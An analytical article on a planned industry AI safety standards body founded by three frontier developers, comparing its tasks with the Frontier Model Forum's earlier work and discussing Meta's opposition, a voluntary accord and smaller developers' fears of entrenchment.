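When Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, the Frontier Model Forum described itself as "the only industry-supported body dedicated to advancing the safety of frontier AI models". Three of its founders now want a second such body. They may have decided the Forum was too weak for their plans, or the Forum's preparatory work may have allowed a stronger organisation to start with definitions the companies already shared.

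The table lists the Authority's planned tasks alongside the Forum's existing work. The titles and dates come from the Forum's list of publications.

| Planned task of the Authority | What the Forum had already done | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for outside testing before release | *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025), which recommends such tests "where appropriate" | A common standard, and perhaps tests run by the Authority |
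| Rules for reporting incidents | A brief on sharing, reporting and response (May 2026), which separates the three terms | Rules on what a developer must report |
| Spelling out how companies keep their safety promises | Briefs and reports on frontier AI frameworks (2024 to 2026) | A benchmark for judging whether a company has kept its word |
| Accrediting auditors | A description of three roles for outside assessors | A qualification that assessors would have to earn |
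| Deciding which models need assessment | A loose definition of "frontier" for admitting members | A measured threshold |

The Forum had covered nearly every subject on the list, but it only described them and left the decisions to its members. The Authority would begin with those decisions. This supports the idea that the Forum laid groundwork in vocabulary. A group that wants to accredit auditors can save months if six companies already agree on what an outside assessment is.

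But if the founders had been satisfied with the Forum, the obvious step would have been to give it these tasks. It already has staff, a legal agreement on sharing information and a working relationship with all six companies. About three months after Meserole asked Congress to build on existing channels for sharing information, half of the Forum's members were planning an organisation that would write its own rules on reporting incidents.

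The planners had at least one good reason to create a new body that doesn't reflect badly on the Forum's work. The Forum's board consists entirely of employees of the six companies, so few people would trust it to decide who may audit those companies. Siegel made a similar distinction in his emails with Ito, insisting that FINRA "is not an industry group" and that industry merely pays for it. Outsiders such as Barnes were under discussion, which suggests that the planners understood the problem.

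The other likely reason is Meta's membership. The Forum works by agreement, and Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards, so a binding standard would have had little chance there. A new organisation would let the three go ahead without Meta. The plan therefore looks more like a sign of the Forum's weakness than a result of its groundwork, and that weakness lies more in its membership and rules than in the quality of its papers.

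Some of the push also came from outside, since the White House wanted the three to agree before it would act and would have wanted this whatever the Forum had achieved. The Authority's first standards should help to show how much it draws on the Forum's work. If they adopt the Forum's three roles for assessors, or its distinction between reporting an incident and sharing a warning, that work will have been of practical use.

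The Authority would be weaker than the organisation Hassabis proposed in July, which was to have federal oversight. Unlike a broker expelled from FINRA, a developer that the Authority refused to certify could stay in business. Anthropic has accepted much less than the agency Amodei wanted. The three asked for federal oversight first, which counts somewhat against the suspicion that they invented the Authority to avoid regulation. Some suspicion remains, because a company loses little by asking for a regulator that the White House is unlikely to create, and a working Authority could become an argument for not creating one. Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI, according to Stan.

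### Meta's opposition and the fear of entrenchment

According to ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg believes each company should take responsibility for the safety of its own products. Huang has called AI safety an engineering problem that companies should solve themselves. Both have commercial reasons for saying so. Meta is trying to catch up with the three companies planning the standards body, and Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone who trains large models, so a slowdown would reduce its sales.

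Zuckerberg also proposed an alternative, a voluntary safety accord that he reportedly pitched to President Trump at a state dinner for China's leader, Xi Jinping, and then drafted (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). The Associated Press reported that the accord, signed on 29 September, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. This suits a company that would rather be checked on its own than against a common standard. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, while Microsoft and Amazon attended the ceremony but did not sign. The two approaches could still be compatible, because the accord calls for an auditor and the Authority would decide who is qualified to be one.

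Smaller developers worry about who will write the standards. On 13 September Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails, and said the dispute was about who drafts them, which companies can take part and whom they are meant to protect. Cohere competes with the three planners, and its safety framework scored lowest of the 12 that Stelling and colleagues assessed, so a demanding standard would probably require a lot of work from it. Gomez has no inside knowledge of the plan to support his accusation, but his question about participation is fair whatever his motives.

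The Authority would set the benchmarks that decide which models need assessment, and the three companies that want to found it make some of the leading models. At first, most of the burden would fall on those three companies. The people who described the plan expect the first round of assessments to leave out Meta and many developers of open models, unless their models reach the threshold. This suggests that the founding companies are not trying to raise their rivals' costs.

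The greater risk would come later, if large customers, insurers or a government agency started asking for the Authority's approval. Cohere or an open-model developer would then have to meet standards it had no part in writing, and pay auditors accredited by its competitors' organisation. The planners could reduce this risk by giving smaller developers a vote before the first standard is final, but they had not settled the membership rules by late September. One person who had worked with the Forum, speaking anonymously, doubted that the Authority would solve the underlying problem, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new institution.

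Meta may soon test the threshold. On 12 October it launched a family of models that it says can compete at the frontier (Fried, 2026, *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*). The Forum had already accepted Meta as a frontier developer in 2024. If the Authority reaches the same view, it will have to ask Meta for access to its models, with no legal power to insist, even though Meta's chief executive opposes the whole idea.
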